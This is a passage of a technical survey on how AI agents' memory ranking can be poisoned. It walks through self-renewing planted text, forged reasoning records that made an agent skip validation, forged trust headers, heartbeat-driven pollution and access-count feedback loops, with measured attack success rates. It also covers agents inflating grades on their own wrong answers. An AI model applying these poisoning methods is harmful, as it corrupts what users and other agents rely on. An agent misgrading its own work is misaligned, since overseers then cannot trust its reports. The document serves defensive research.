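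When recency is measured from an entry's creation date, reading the entry does not make it more recent, but saving a copy creates a new entry with a new date. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested planted text that sends the agent back to the attacker's web page to read and store the text again. They first tried this on a memory that keeps only a fixed window of the most recent text. Ordinary planted text disappeared once the window had filled, while the self-renewing text was still present in each of the roughly 20 later rounds. They did not test time-weighted ranking, but in a store that uses it, each new copy would start with full recency.

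Every retrieval raises an entry's access count, whatever the query was about. Twenty recalls in answer to questions about office parking count in full when someone later asks about resetting a password. In Mem0's penicillin test, the warm-up queries built up the trivia article's retrieval history, which then skewed the results for a later question about the user's allergy.

*MAFIA* (2026) studies an attacker who is an ordinary user of a shared memory store and sees the agent's answers but not its scores or top-k results. Such an attacker could raise a planted entry's access count by asking plain questions about its subject. A filter for hostile queries would not catch these questions, because they are harmless in themselves.

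Attackers without access to the agent have to rely on other people's queries to retrieve a planted entry, so it helps to choose text that comes up often. In *Hub-based memory poisoning*, a graduate thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, Root selects conversations in parts of the embedding space from which many unrelated queries retrieve, so the attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask. Root finds that these conversations displace legitimate context and make the agent's answers worse overall. The thesis covers similarity rather than access counts, but an entry that comes up on many subjects would also collect accesses faster than one that comes up on a single subject.

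A single planted entry takes one place in the top-k and leaves the others to legitimate entries that may contradict it, but k near-duplicates can take them all. *MemoryGraft* (2025) measures this as the attacker's share of all items retrieved across all test queries. If k is 5 and each query retrieves one planted entry, the retrieval success rate is 100% but the attacker's share is only 20%. If each query retrieves five copies, both are 100%.

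Yang and colleagues used a database of 3,000 entries and gave the agent 300 tasks that led it to the attacker's page. Their attack left about 240 copies of the payload in the store, compared with about 100 for simpler attacks. These copies made up roughly 8% of the store but about 46% of the 50 entries that ranked highest for later, unrelated tasks, partly because the attack varied the text around the payload to match many common subjects. Assuming 300 visits to a hostile page is generous to the attacker. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the memory stored the raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when the agent first condensed its experience into reflections or lessons.

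The retriever in that test ranked by cosine similarity alone, so the copies needed no boost from recency or access counts. If the ranking also used access counts, every search that returned five copies would raise the counts of all five.

### Why the count itself is untested

Researchers have tended to rule out repetition deliberately. Tian and colleagues allow their attacker a single interaction, to avoid what they call "trivial volume-based attacks". *MAFIA* limits the number of attack queries because an attacker with no limit could swamp the legitimate entries by volume, leaving no competition for the top-k to study. These limits make for a harder test of whether an attacker can get text stored, but they also exclude the repetition that would raise an entry's access count.

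The systems under test often have no usage boost either. *Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack called MemPoison, which is separate from Gao and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. It targets three memory systems, including Mem0's, that all rank by embedding similarity. The attacker optimizes a short trigger phrase, and queries containing it returned the single planted entry first more than 95% of the time, even with 7,000 legitimate entries in the store. A boost adds nothing to an entry that already ranks first, but it matters to attackers who can't get the victim to use a particular phrase and whose text is only a fair match for what people ask.

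The closest test of a multiplicative weight is *Membrane* (2026), a defensive memory that stores lessons about safe and unsafe requests and ranks them by similarity times weight. Entries that an attacker wrote directly into the store at the full weight of 1.0 appeared in 3.5% to 9.2% of the retrieved sets of lessons, compared with 2.3% to 7.5% for a second attacker's entries, which had to pass through the normal learning process. This small difference suggests that a high weight does little for an entry that is a poor match. But the two attackers also wrote their entries differently, and a weight of 1.0 is far short of the fivefold range in Memory Decay.

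*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) inserts misleading observations into an agent's memory and compares the memory with and without *retention scoring*, which rates how much each entry is worth keeping and which the paper treats as a defence. The version without scoring also lacks the system's way of prioritizing branches of the tree, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scoring, let alone the effect of access counts.

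The way a system calculates relevance also affects how large a boost the attacker needs. Reciprocal rank fusion, which combines keyword and vector searches by position, gives first place only 1.15 times the score of tenth. Gao and colleagues compared hybrid search with vector search alone on Mem0's system. With 500 background records, about 21% of answers followed the planted text under vector search, compared with between 39% and 44% under hybrid search. Neither version had a usage boost, and the keyword search itself may explain part of the gap. Still, adding a large boost to hybrid search seems unwise, because it was already more vulnerable in this test and has smaller gaps between ranks.

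### Repetition as a track record

In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) let the attacker write to memory repeatedly. Their attack, FARMA, forges records of the agent's own past reasoning. The attacker first writes three entries asserting that some safety check has already taken place. In each of ten further cycles, the attacker adds an entry that cites the earlier ones as precedent and gives a running total of them. The attacker writes each of these later entries to both the agent's store of past reasoning and its general memory, so the two stores end up with 13 and 10 forged entries respectively.

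An agent that imports patient records skipped its validation step in all 50 trials on each of three models. A question-answering agent did what the attacker wanted in 52% of trials and a shopping agent in 48%. Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the difference to what else was in the prompt. The import agent makes a yes-or-no decision with no competing evidence in its prompt, while the other two agents' prompts also contain retrieved passages or product listings.

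Repeating the forged entries is meant to help the attack in three ways. More of them should reach the top-k, they should outnumber legitimate records when a defence looks for outliers, and a long run of precedents should influence the model more than a single one. The results support the second reason. A-MemGuard, a defence that flags entries at odds with the majority, left the success rate at 100% for the import agent, and the drops to 46% and 38% for the others were within the margin of error.

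The first reason, which concerns ranking, remains an assertion. Karamchandani and colleagues say the three initial entries are unreliable on their own, but report no retrieval rates for three entries against thirteen. Their comparison run uses an empty memory, so it can't show whether the forged entries would displace legitimate ones.

The researchers' own defence, SENTINEL, cut the attack's success rate to 0% for the import and shopping agents and 6% for the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 legitimate records. If an entry claims a number of past runs, one of SENTINEL's checks compares that number with the count of matching entries in the store. In a preliminary test, though, SENTINEL did little to stop an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased to avoid them.

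FARMA's running total works like an access count, but it is part of the entry's text. A real access count is harder to forge because the software maintains it and an entry's text can't change it. However, this attacker has write access to the memory and sets each forged entry's source field to "agent" and its trust field to "verified". If the same interface accepted a last-access time or an access count, the attacker could enter a thousand accesses without running a query. Karamchandani and colleagues did not test this.

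### Labels, dates and the message envelope

A model may also judge an entry by the metadata that arrives with it. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, studies this for messages between agents. The "envelope" is the set of claims attached to a message about who sent it and how far to trust it. In the attack, one agent asks another to install a tool that would send confidential files to the attacker. Han ran the attack 1,200 times on three agent programs and five Chinese models, varying the label the receiving agent saw and whether the attacker added a forged header line presenting the message as coming directly from the user.

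Han counts a breach whenever the model fails to refuse outright. On Claude Code, a strong warning that the message was untrusted cut the breach rate from 74% to 13%. The forged header, a one-line claim about origin, raised it back to 52%. On HERMES the header raised the rate from 34% to 52%, but on OpenClaw, with the same warning, the rate went from 28% to 23%, which could easily be chance. The header can therefore undo most of the warning's benefit or none of it, depending on how the agent program assembles the prompt.

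Han does not vary timestamps. The closest evidence comes from a second experiment, which used only one of the five models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Han gave the agent memories of having received the same request before. In one memory the agent had refused, and in the other it had complied. When the agent held both, they had the same date and only their order varied. Order made no significant difference to the breach rate, which was 41.2% with the compliant memory first and 43.8% with the refusal first (p = 0.87). This model therefore did not just follow whichever memory came last, but the result doesn't show how it would treat two different dates or whether other models would behave the same way.

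The same experiment suggests how much it matters when one of two conflicting entries misses the top-k. The breach rate was 40.0% with no memory, 81.2% with only the memory of complying, and 6.2% with only the memory of refusing. On average, adding the refusal to the compliant memory roughly halved the breach rate. Han wrote both records directly into the agents' memory files, without a ranking step. A ranked search that returned the compliant record but not the refusal would put the agent in the 81.2% condition. The one exception to the average was OpenClaw with a weaker label, where adding the refusal to the compliant memory made little difference. These per-program figures rest on 20 runs each.

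### What happens to the displaced entry

If the score depends on use, an entry that drops out of the top-k once becomes less likely to return. The example of 0.80 against 0.70 shows this under the plugin's full formula if k is 1 and one query a day arrives on the subject. On day 0, the agent has used both entries, and the planted one has just reached 20 accesses. From then on, the search returns the planted entry every day, which raises its access count and resets the time since its last access. The legitimate entry stays at 3 accesses, and the time since its last access keeps growing.

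| Day | Planted entry | Legitimate entry | Legitimate entry, if it matched perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.882 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

On day 1, the two entries have almost the same score. The gap then widens, almost entirely because the legitimate entry's score decays. The last column shows the legitimate entry's score for a query that matches it with a similarity of 1, the highest possible. From day 8, even that query returns the planted entry, assuming the planted entry still matches it at 0.70, so the user can no longer recover the correct information by asking a better question.

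A single planted entry does the most harm when k is 1, because it takes the only slot. When k is 5, it pushes out only the fifth-best legitimate entry, and retrieval keeps refreshing the top four. To stop the best entry from being refreshed too, an attacker needs enough planted copies to fill all five slots.

Low scores can lead to deletion. MemoryBank uses retention to decide what to forget. A legitimate entry recalled three times has a retention of 0.08 ten days after its last recall, while a planted entry recalled twenty times, most recently yesterday, has 0.95. Other designs remove entries by age. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an agent's memory may delete older entries in favour of newer ones, or merge details from a new entry into an old one. A merge could leave the legitimate entry in the store under its own name but with the attacker's content.

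Deleting correct entries also makes the damage outlast the attack. When Gao and colleagues removed planted material from the retrieved entries, most answers became correct again, but the model still had access to the correct entries. If the store has already deleted those, removing the planted entry leaves the agent with no answer or with whatever entry ranks next.

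## Why do access counts reinforce themselves without an attacker?

Access counts depend on the ranking and also change it. When an entry ranks in the top-k, the search returns it and the software adds one to its access count. The higher count raises the entry's usage boost, which helps it reach the top-k for the next query. An entry that just missed the top-k gains nothing, so it starts the next search slightly further behind.

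The loop can start without an attacker. If a store holds two entries that answer the same question equally well, the wording of the first query determines which one the search returns. That entry then has a slightly higher access count for reasons unrelated to its quality.

### Early luck in an urn

The standard model of such a loop is the Pólya urn, which Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya published in 1923. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same colour. For a memory store with two entries, each colour stands for an entry, the number of balls of that colour is the entry's access count plus one, and each draw is a query that returns one entry.

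The table shows how the share of white balls changes over three runs of ten draws. The random numbers are the decimal digits of pi, taken two at a time.

| Draws so far | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| 5 | 57% | 86% | 29% |
| 10 | 58% | 92% | 25% |

The two colours start out equal in each run, but white ends up with 7 of the 12 balls in run 1, 11 in run 2 and 3 in run 3. Further draws would probably not reverse these results. The chance that the colour behind after ten draws eventually holds the larger share is 27% in run 1, 1 in 2,048 in run 2 and 3% in run 3.

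Early draws matter most because each new ball counts for less as the urn fills. The first draw moves white's share by 17 percentage points, and the hundredth moves it by less than one. The share always settles, but before the first draw every final value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If memory worked like this urn, a fifth of equally good pairs would end up with one entry getting more than 90% of the retrievals.

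### Why a top-k cut-off is harsher

In the urn, the colour that has fallen behind still comes up in proportion to its share. Even at the end of run 2, black has a 1 in 12 chance on the next draw. A ranked search doesn't choose at random, so if two entries always match equally well and k is 1, the entry it returns first scores higher from then on, and the search returns it for every later query.

Real queries vary, so the trailing entry can catch up if a query matches it clearly better. Under the OpenClaw plugin's access boost, its match must be 7% better than the leader's after the leader's first recall and 18% better after the fifth. Scores in Mem0's eight-entry test were so close that five recalls would have put an entry ahead of any that the agent had never recalled.

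The cut-off also removes much of the protection that a slow-growing boost gives in an urn model. In an urn, if the chance of drawing a colour grows more slowly than its count, as with mnemex's n^0.6 or a logarithm, the shares of two equally good entries drift back towards equality in the long run because the trailing entry is still drawn sometimes. In a ranked search, the cut-off excludes the trailing entry, and slower growth only reduces how much better it must match a query to be retrieved.

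With a larger k, more entries gain counts at each search, but those ranked below the top k still gain none. Take k = 2 and three entries with similarities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. Each search adds one to the counts of the first two and nothing to the third. After 14 searches, the third entry stays in third place even for a query that matches it perfectly, if the other two still match as well as before. The initial difference of 0.01 between second and third place is a hundred times the difference between Mem0's two support-ticket entries.

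### Cumulative advantage in science, music and search

Sociologists call this pattern *cumulative advantage*, or the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Robert Merton applied the idea to scientific credit in 1968, and Derek de Solla Price later used an urn-like model to explain why a few papers receive so many citations.

Citation data alone can't show how much of a paper's success was luck, because each paper has only one history. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided this problem by using an online music market and splitting its visitors into separate groups, each of which saw only its own download counts. Downloads were spread more unequally across songs in these groups than among visitors who saw no counts, and the same song could do well in one group and badly in another. Quality still had some influence,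 since the best songs rarely did very badly.

In recommendation systems, the same effect is called *popularity bias*. The system learns from clicks, but people can click only on what it has shown them. Search engines have a related problem because people click on the top results partly for their position. In both cases, people can still choose not to click on a bad result. Memory that counts retrievals lacks this check, because an entry's access count rises whenever a search returns it, even if the entry is useless.

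### How unequal use becomes

In *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) measured how unevenly an agent's accesses spread over its memory. In one set of tests, the agent moved at random through five kinds of network of connected states, including a *scale-free* one, in which a few states have many connections and most have few.

They used two measures of inequality. The Gini coefficient is 0 if every entry has the same number of accesses and approaches 1 if a single entry has them all. The max/median ratio divides the highest access count by the middle one. For example, four entries with 1, 2, 3 and 14 accesses have the same Gini coefficient (0.5) as four with 0, 0, 10 and 10, but the max/median ratio is 5.6 for the first set and 2 for the second. The ratio can therefore reveal that a single entry has far more accesses than the rest when the Gini coefficient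 does not.

On the scale-free network, Song and Cai found:

| Retrieval rule | Gini coefficient | Max/median |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.350 | 5.25 |
| By recency | 0.584 | 17.25 |
| Uniform, no preference | 0.595 | 17.00 |
| By frequency | 0.633 | 38.00 |

Most of the rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.350 to 0.633 comes simply from retrieving a limited number of entries. Uniform retrieval, which doesn't favour frequently accessed states, already raises it to 0.595, or 87% of the total increase. Frequency ranking mainly affects the very top of the distribution, where it more than doubles the max/median ratio. This fits the loop, in which a few entries gain far higher counts while the rest of the distribution changes little.

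The scale-free network gave the most extreme result of the five. Frequency ranking also doubled the ratio on a network of mixed structure, from 3.38 to 7.14, but raised it by only 21% to 28% on the other three. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Use is uneven in other memory systems too. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the most-used 10% of memories accounted for between 21.1% and 62.0% of all insertions into agents' prompts, depending on the setting. This alone doesn't show a feedback loop, because users may ask about some subjects more often.

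Usage counts can also carry real information. In a separate test, Song and Cai gave more of the prompt to entries the agent had used more often. The agent then mispredicted 80.5% of its visits to rarely visited states, compared with 86.1% when all entries got equal space and 91.7% when less-used entries got more. But the test varied how much prompt space each entry got, not which entries the search returned.

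### When failures can lower a score

An access count can only rise, however badly the retrievals turn out. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a score that can also fall. Each entry has two counters, one for the successful tasks in which the search returned it and one for the failed tasks. Its score, called Memory Worth, is

successes / (successes + failures)

Suppose the first three tasks that retrieve an entry all happen to succeed. Under Memory Worth, the entry's score is 1.0, so the search favours it. If tasks with this entry succeed only half the time in the long run, the next 100 retrievals will bring about 50 successes and 50 failures, and the score will fall to about 53/103, or 0.51. A plain access count would have risen from 3 to 103. With Memory Worth, the extra retrievals that an overrated entry attracts also bring the failures that correct its score.

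Simsek tested this in a simulation with 100 entries, each with a known usefulness between 0 and 1. The agent retrieved eight entries for each of 10,000 tasks, and its chance of success was their average usefulness plus some noise. Retrieval was random but favoured entries with a high Memory Worth, which created a feedback loop. At the end, the ranking by Memory Worth had a correlation of about 0.90 with the ranking by true usefulness (1 means an identical order), compared with 0.89 when retrieval ignored the scores. Retrieval did not narrow to a few entries even without *forced exploration*, which reserves a fixed share of retrievals for random picks.

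Simsek limits the result to a *stationary* world, where each entry's usefulness never changes. The simulation had no adversary trying to skew the scores, and Simsek did not test the loop on rarely needed specialist entries.

The feedback was also weak, which makes the result less reassuring for ranked search. Eight entries share each outcome, so a single entry can move the success rate by at most an eighth. The scores of the best and worst entries should therefore settle near 0.56 and 0.44. Simsek's retrieval rule converts scores into probabilities with a softmax function at a temperature of 3. With scores this close, every entry kept getting chances. The best entry is at most about 45% more likely to be retrieved than the worst, and only 4% more likely if the temperature divides the scores, as it usually does.

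Under a strict top-k cut-off, an entry whose first few retrievals coincided with failures could drop out of the results and never recover. Failures can correct an entry's score only while the search still returns that entry.

In a smaller test, Simsek ranked 20 short texts by a weighted sum of embedding similarity (0.6) and Memory Worth (0.4). One text held facts about Czechoslovakia that stopped being correct after the first 100 tasks. Its score fell from about 0.97 to 0.17 by task 3,000, although its access count would have kept rising with each retrieval.

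### Appearance, use and outcome

Whether a loop can correct itself depends on which of three events the system counts. An entry *appears* when the search puts it into the context window, and the agent *uses* it if it influences an answer or action. The *outcome* is whether the agent did better or worse as a result. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an entry's presence in the context doesn't prove that the agent used it, and that using it doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

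*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) examined 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent with several memory systems. A second language model read the records and judged whether each delivered entry was relevant, whether the agent acted on it and what happened next. Depending on the set-up, between 71.5% and 98.6% of the entries in an average delivery were irrelevant, and between 51.3% and 79.7% of the relevant ones went unused. The agent acted on only 0.4% to 4.1% of the entries in an average delivery, so if each delivery raised an entry's access count, nearly all the increases would go to entries the agent did not act on.

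Counting an entry only when the agent acts on it would remove most of this error. Of the 714 entries that the agent acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm, 64 had no effect, and the judge could not determine the effect of the other 213. But detecting use takes much more work than incrementing a counter. Xu and colleagues' judge had to read long stretches of each run, and in these tests it also had the correct solution to every task.

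Counting how often an entry is used in answers also leaves part of the feedback loop in place. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a memory that updates an entry's importance according to its contribution to the answer. An entry can contribute only if the search returns it, so entries that already rank highly still have more chances to gain importance. A useful entry that the search never returns gains none.

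Scoring entries by task outcomes can penalize harmful ones, but the result of a whole task is a crude measure of what one entry did. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 89 of the 383 runs in which a memory helped still failed, and 5 of the 16 in which a memory did harm succeeded. A score based on task results would misjudge the memory in all 94 of these runs. Simsek found a similar problem with entries that were useful only for hard tasks. Those tasks failed more often whatever the agent recalled, and the ranking by Memory Worth was negatively correlated with true usefulness (−0.33).

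Entries that are retrieved together also share credit. Simsek paired an entry of usefulness 0.90 with one of 0.05 and always retrieved both. After 10,000 tasks, both had a Memory Worth of about 0.49. The scores separated meaningfully only when the useful entry was retrieved without the other in about 30% of tasks.

In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the "memory-reward trap", in which an entry that contributes nothing gets credit for successes that other entries caused. They show mathematically that further retrievals make the estimate of the entry's value more precise but don't remove the bias. In their stress test, 10% of the initial entries were noise, and each noisy entry received an average of 3.7 positive updates over ten rounds. When they added a bonus for rarely retrieved entries, the average rose to 7.2, because more of the noisy entries appeared in successful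 tasks. An agent that grades its own work adds another source of error. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such an agent can reward a wrong answer that looks right.

*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (Behnam, 2026) proves that if every search returns the same number of entries (a fixed k), no amount of data can determine how much any entry contributes to success, even when the entries don't always appear together. Suppose every search returns two entries. If each entry contributed 0.1 more than assumed, and the success rate without any memory were 0.2 lower, the expected results would be the same. The same records could therefore come from a store of useful entries or useless ones.

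Differences between entries can still show up if their contributions add together and the search returns them in enough different combinations. This is why Simsek could rank entries with k fixed at 8. Those differences are enough to rank entries, but not to decide whether an entry is worth keeping.

Behnam's remedy varies the number of entries returned and reserves some places for relevant entries that the search has returned least often. On a shared store built from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, it raised the proportion of entries with a measurable contribution from 0.1% to 79.7%, but accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points because the less-used entries sometimes displaced ones that held the answer. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations where ordinary top-k search had found only 24% of the relevant evidence.

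## What happens when the agent's own background activity counts as use?

Queries the agent triggers itself can raise an entry's access count, which designers treat as a sign that users need the entry. Users word their questions differently each time, which gives an entry outside the top-k an occasional chance to get back in. A timed search uses nearly the same words every time, which mostly removes that chance.

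### Searches that no user asked for

Personal agents such as OpenClaw have a *heartbeat*, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals to work through a list of standing tasks. The agent may then read email, news feeds, code repositories or social platforms, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). If it finds nothing that needs the user's attention, it replies with a fixed code, which the software hides by default.

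Besides heartbeats, background work includes scheduled jobs, health checks and self-reviews, any of which can include a self-triggered query. A scheduled job runs at a set time, for example to summarize the day's calendar each morning. A health check tests whether something the agent looks after, such as a website or a backup, still works. In a self-review, the agent goes over its recent work and writes down lessons.

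Such queries tend to return the same entries. An embedding model gives the same text the same vector, so a check with the same wording ranks the entries in the same order if the store hasn't changed. A new date or status line shifts the vector slightly, which may swap two nearly tied entries but won't reorder entries whose scores are far apart. Each check also shifts the usage boost further towards the entries it returns.

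According to Zhang and colleagues, the language model in OpenClaw processes a heartbeat much like a user message. The OpenClaw plugin counts automatic recalls as uses, so each heartbeat would count too, unless the plugin treats heartbeats differently from messages.

Background activity can reinforce an entry through its count, its content or its grade. In the *count loop*, retrieving an entry raises its access count, which raises its ranking and makes it more likely to be retrieved again. In the *content loop*, the agent stores recalled text again as if it were new, which is called re-ingestion, and the copies seem to corroborate one another. In the *grade loop*, the agent scores its own memories and relies on the high-scoring ones when it produces new memories. Researchers have measured parts of the content and grade loops. For queries the agent triggers itself, the count loop is still inferred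 from the scoring formulas and the way these agents run.

### The count loop

In the earlier overtaking example, the planted entry needed 20 accesses to outrank a more relevant legitimate entry. Suppose the agent runs a check every 30 minutes, and each check returns the planted entry but not the legitimate one. The planted entry reaches 20 accesses after ten hours, even if the attacker does nothing more once the text is stored and no user asks about it.

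A planted entry takes longer to outrank a legitimate entry that has a longer history. The times below assume the same relevances as before (0.70 for the planted entry and 0.80 for the legitimate one), equal recency, and the OpenClaw plugin's logarithmic rule.

| Accesses of the legitimate entry | Accesses the planted entry needs | Time with a check every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 hours |
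| 3 | 20 | 10 hours |
| 10 | 64 | 32 hours |
| 30 | 211 | 4.4 days |
| 100 | 814 | 17 days |

The logarithm seemed to protect well-used entries because an attacker who had to wait for users' questions might never collect 814 accesses. When background activity on a timer also counts as use, the attacker can collect them in two and a half weeks.

Recency shortens these times because the check also resets the planted entry's last-access time every half hour. If the agent last recalled the legitimate entry three days ago, the plugin's decay factor lowers that entry's score from 0.911 to 0.828. The planted entry then needs only six accesses, or three hours.

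If the check returned both the planted entry and the legitimate one, their counts would rise together and the legitimate entry would stay ahead. A planted entry is dangerous when it matches both the check's query and a user's later question. In the billing example, a planted note on the state of the latest release could match a half-hourly check of deployments and a developer's question about how to release the service, while the instruction to run the database migration first would match only the developer's question. An attacker may be able to guess what the check will search for if the product comes with a standard list of background tasks.

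The same thing can happen without an attacker. After 30 days, a harmless note that last night's backup succeeded would have 1,440 accesses and a boost of 1.73 under the plugin's rule. It would outrank any equally recent entry that had no accesses and was less than 1.73 times as relevant. A timer triggers these accesses, so their number reflects only how often it runs, whereas repeated questions from different users would suggest that people need the note.

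Mem0's Memory Decay keeps a history of 20 touches for each entry. Background checks that touch an entry every half hour would fill that history in ten hours and push out any record of the user's own recalls.

### The content loop

Suppose a check recalls a planted entry, the agent writes a note in its log that the information is still current, and the memory saves the note. The next search finds two entries that agree. The note contains no new evidence, but it has a later date and may omit the claim's source. If every check adds a note and the search returns five entries, the original and four notes could fill all five places within two hours. This assumes that the software doesn't merge duplicates and that the notes match the query better than the legitimate entries.

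Copies can mislead an agent that treats agreement between entries as evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each independent report in its favour triples the odds. Three independent reports raise the odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%, but one report and two copies of it raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75%. An agent can tell these cases apart only if the entries still record their sources.

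Zhang and colleagues tested the first pass through this loop, in which outside text enters memory during a heartbeat. In OpenClaw, heartbeats run in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background stays in its context when the user returns. They built a private copy of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and planted false posts on it. Some posts recommended software versions with known security holes, some promoted fictional financial services with hidden flaws, and some cited academic papers that don't exist. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeats.

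In the main memory test, the agent read one false post and then did unrelated tasks. Sometimes the user then asked it to save what it had learned, without mentioning the post. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent a task where the false claim was relevant. They repeated the test with the false post hidden among 19 harmless ones. The table gives the results for agents without web search.

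| User's request to save | False claim saved, one post | Agent misled later | False claim saved, one post in 20 | Agent misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Request naming the memory file | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

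The first row qualifies the word "silent" in the paper's title. The agent read the false posts without the user's knowledge, but it saved them only after the user asked it to save something. OpenClaw can also be set to save material automatically before it condenses a long conversation, but no false claim reached long-term memory in the runs without a request. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per cell, so the dip at "direct instruction" in the harder test may be due to chance.

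Giving the agent web search cut the highest rate of misled answers from 75.6% to 42.2%. The agent chose whether to search, and it sometimes relied on the post even after searching.

Zhang and colleagues call the loss of a claim's origin "source laundering". An agent that searches the web to answer a user's question will probably give a reference the user can check, but if it read and saved the same claim during a heartbeat, it later presents the claim as its own knowledge. The researchers measured saving and later behaviour, and they offer source laundering as their explanation of the danger. Ranking had little to do with the results, because OpenClaw loads its main memory file into the prompt at the start of each session.

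Zhang and colleagues tested the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. In February, its developers received a proposal to remove heartbeats from the session record when they found nothing. The researchers argue that this change would not fix the larger problem, because the agent would still read outside text in the user's session.

The self-renewing text in Yang and colleagues' *Zombie Agents* came closer to a full loop, needing only three initial visits to the attacker's web page. But the loop runs through that page, so blocking the page would stop the renewal but not re-ingestion, where the agent copies from its own store.

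Their larger test produced about 240 stored copies over 300 visits, or 0.8 per visit. The visits alone could account for that total, so it isn't evidence that stored copies produced further copies. An agent that checked the same page every 30 minutes would make 300 visits in just over six days, so the number is less generous than it seemed when users' tasks had to cause the visits. The attacker's text would have to be on a page that the agent monitors, such as a public forum.

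Text can gain trust by passing through memory, as one defence tried by Yang and colleagues shows. It put marks around web content and told the model never to obey anything between them. The prompt placed recalled memories outside the marks, so a sentence marked as untrusted on a web page lost that marking when the agent later recalled it. Attack success stayed above 60% with this defence and with two others that relied on prompt wording.

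*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), from a small Japanese calligraphy business, describes a case with no attacker. The business runs about a dozen AI agents, each reading its own notes at the start of a session and adding to them at the end. One agent's notes had become a list of its mistakes, and the owner kept finding the agent hesitant and defensive. The business suspects that the list caused the hesitation, which led to more corrections and a longer list. When the business emptied another agent's notes, the journal moved to a second file, which grew to 66 KB and covered 144 sessions. This is one company's account of its own system, and the company measured the size of the files but not the harm they did.

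### How a stored mistake produces the next one

A wrong entry can also spread without anyone copying its text, because agents imitate the examples they recall. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this *experience-following* in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. The more similar a new task is to a remembered one, the more similar the agent's output is to the remembered output. If the remembered output was wrong, the new one is likely to be wrong too, and the agent may store it as another example.

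The experiments used three agents, one that answered questions about health records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four storage rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
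|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything led to worse results than storing nothing new, though the difference was clear for only two of the three agents. Storing only what a language model approved helped a great deal with health records, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples.

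To check whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same examples with correct outputs in place of the stored ones. Performance improved at once. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored everything or whatever a language model approved, but closed when it stored only work that had passed the strict check.

Unreliable grades can also cause good entries to be deleted. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting examples whose past uses had gone badly on average. This raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% when the grades came from the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when they came from the language model.

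Another of their rules deletes entries that the agent has retrieved too rarely in a given period. It shrank the stores considerably and usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. None of these tests included self-triggered queries, though. In an agent that runs a check every half hour, such a rule would keep the entries that the check returns and delete an emergency contact that nobody had needed yet.

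### The grade loop

In ordinary use, an agent rarely has an answer key, so it often grades its own work. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* studies what happens when those grades go into memory with the work. Let r be the grade the agent gives an entry and U the entry's true value, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The inflation of the grade is

b = r − U

A wrong answer that the agent approves has b = 1. The paper defines the *Echo Gap* by two conditions, where n is the number of times the agent reuses an entry:

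E[b | U = 0] > 0

Cov(b, n | U = 0) > 0

The first condition is that wrong entries get grades that are too high on average. The second is that, among wrong entries, the agent reuses the most overrated ones more often. If the search ranks entries by grade and some wrong entries are more overrated than others, the second condition follows almost automatically from the first.

The first condition held for all three models tested on factual questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 approved 41% and GPT-5.4-mini approved 54%. The correctness checks were not identical across models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

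Inflated grades can change the ranking. Suppose a store has 90 correct entries with a grade of 1 and 10 wrong ones, and the chance of retrieving an entry is proportional to e^(r/T), where r is its grade and T, here 0.5, sets how strongly the search favours high grades. The wrong entries receive 1.5% of retrievals if they have an accurate grade of 0, but 6.9% if the agent grades them 0.8. Even if the search ignores grades, an agent that sees a high grade next to an entry may rely more on that entry.

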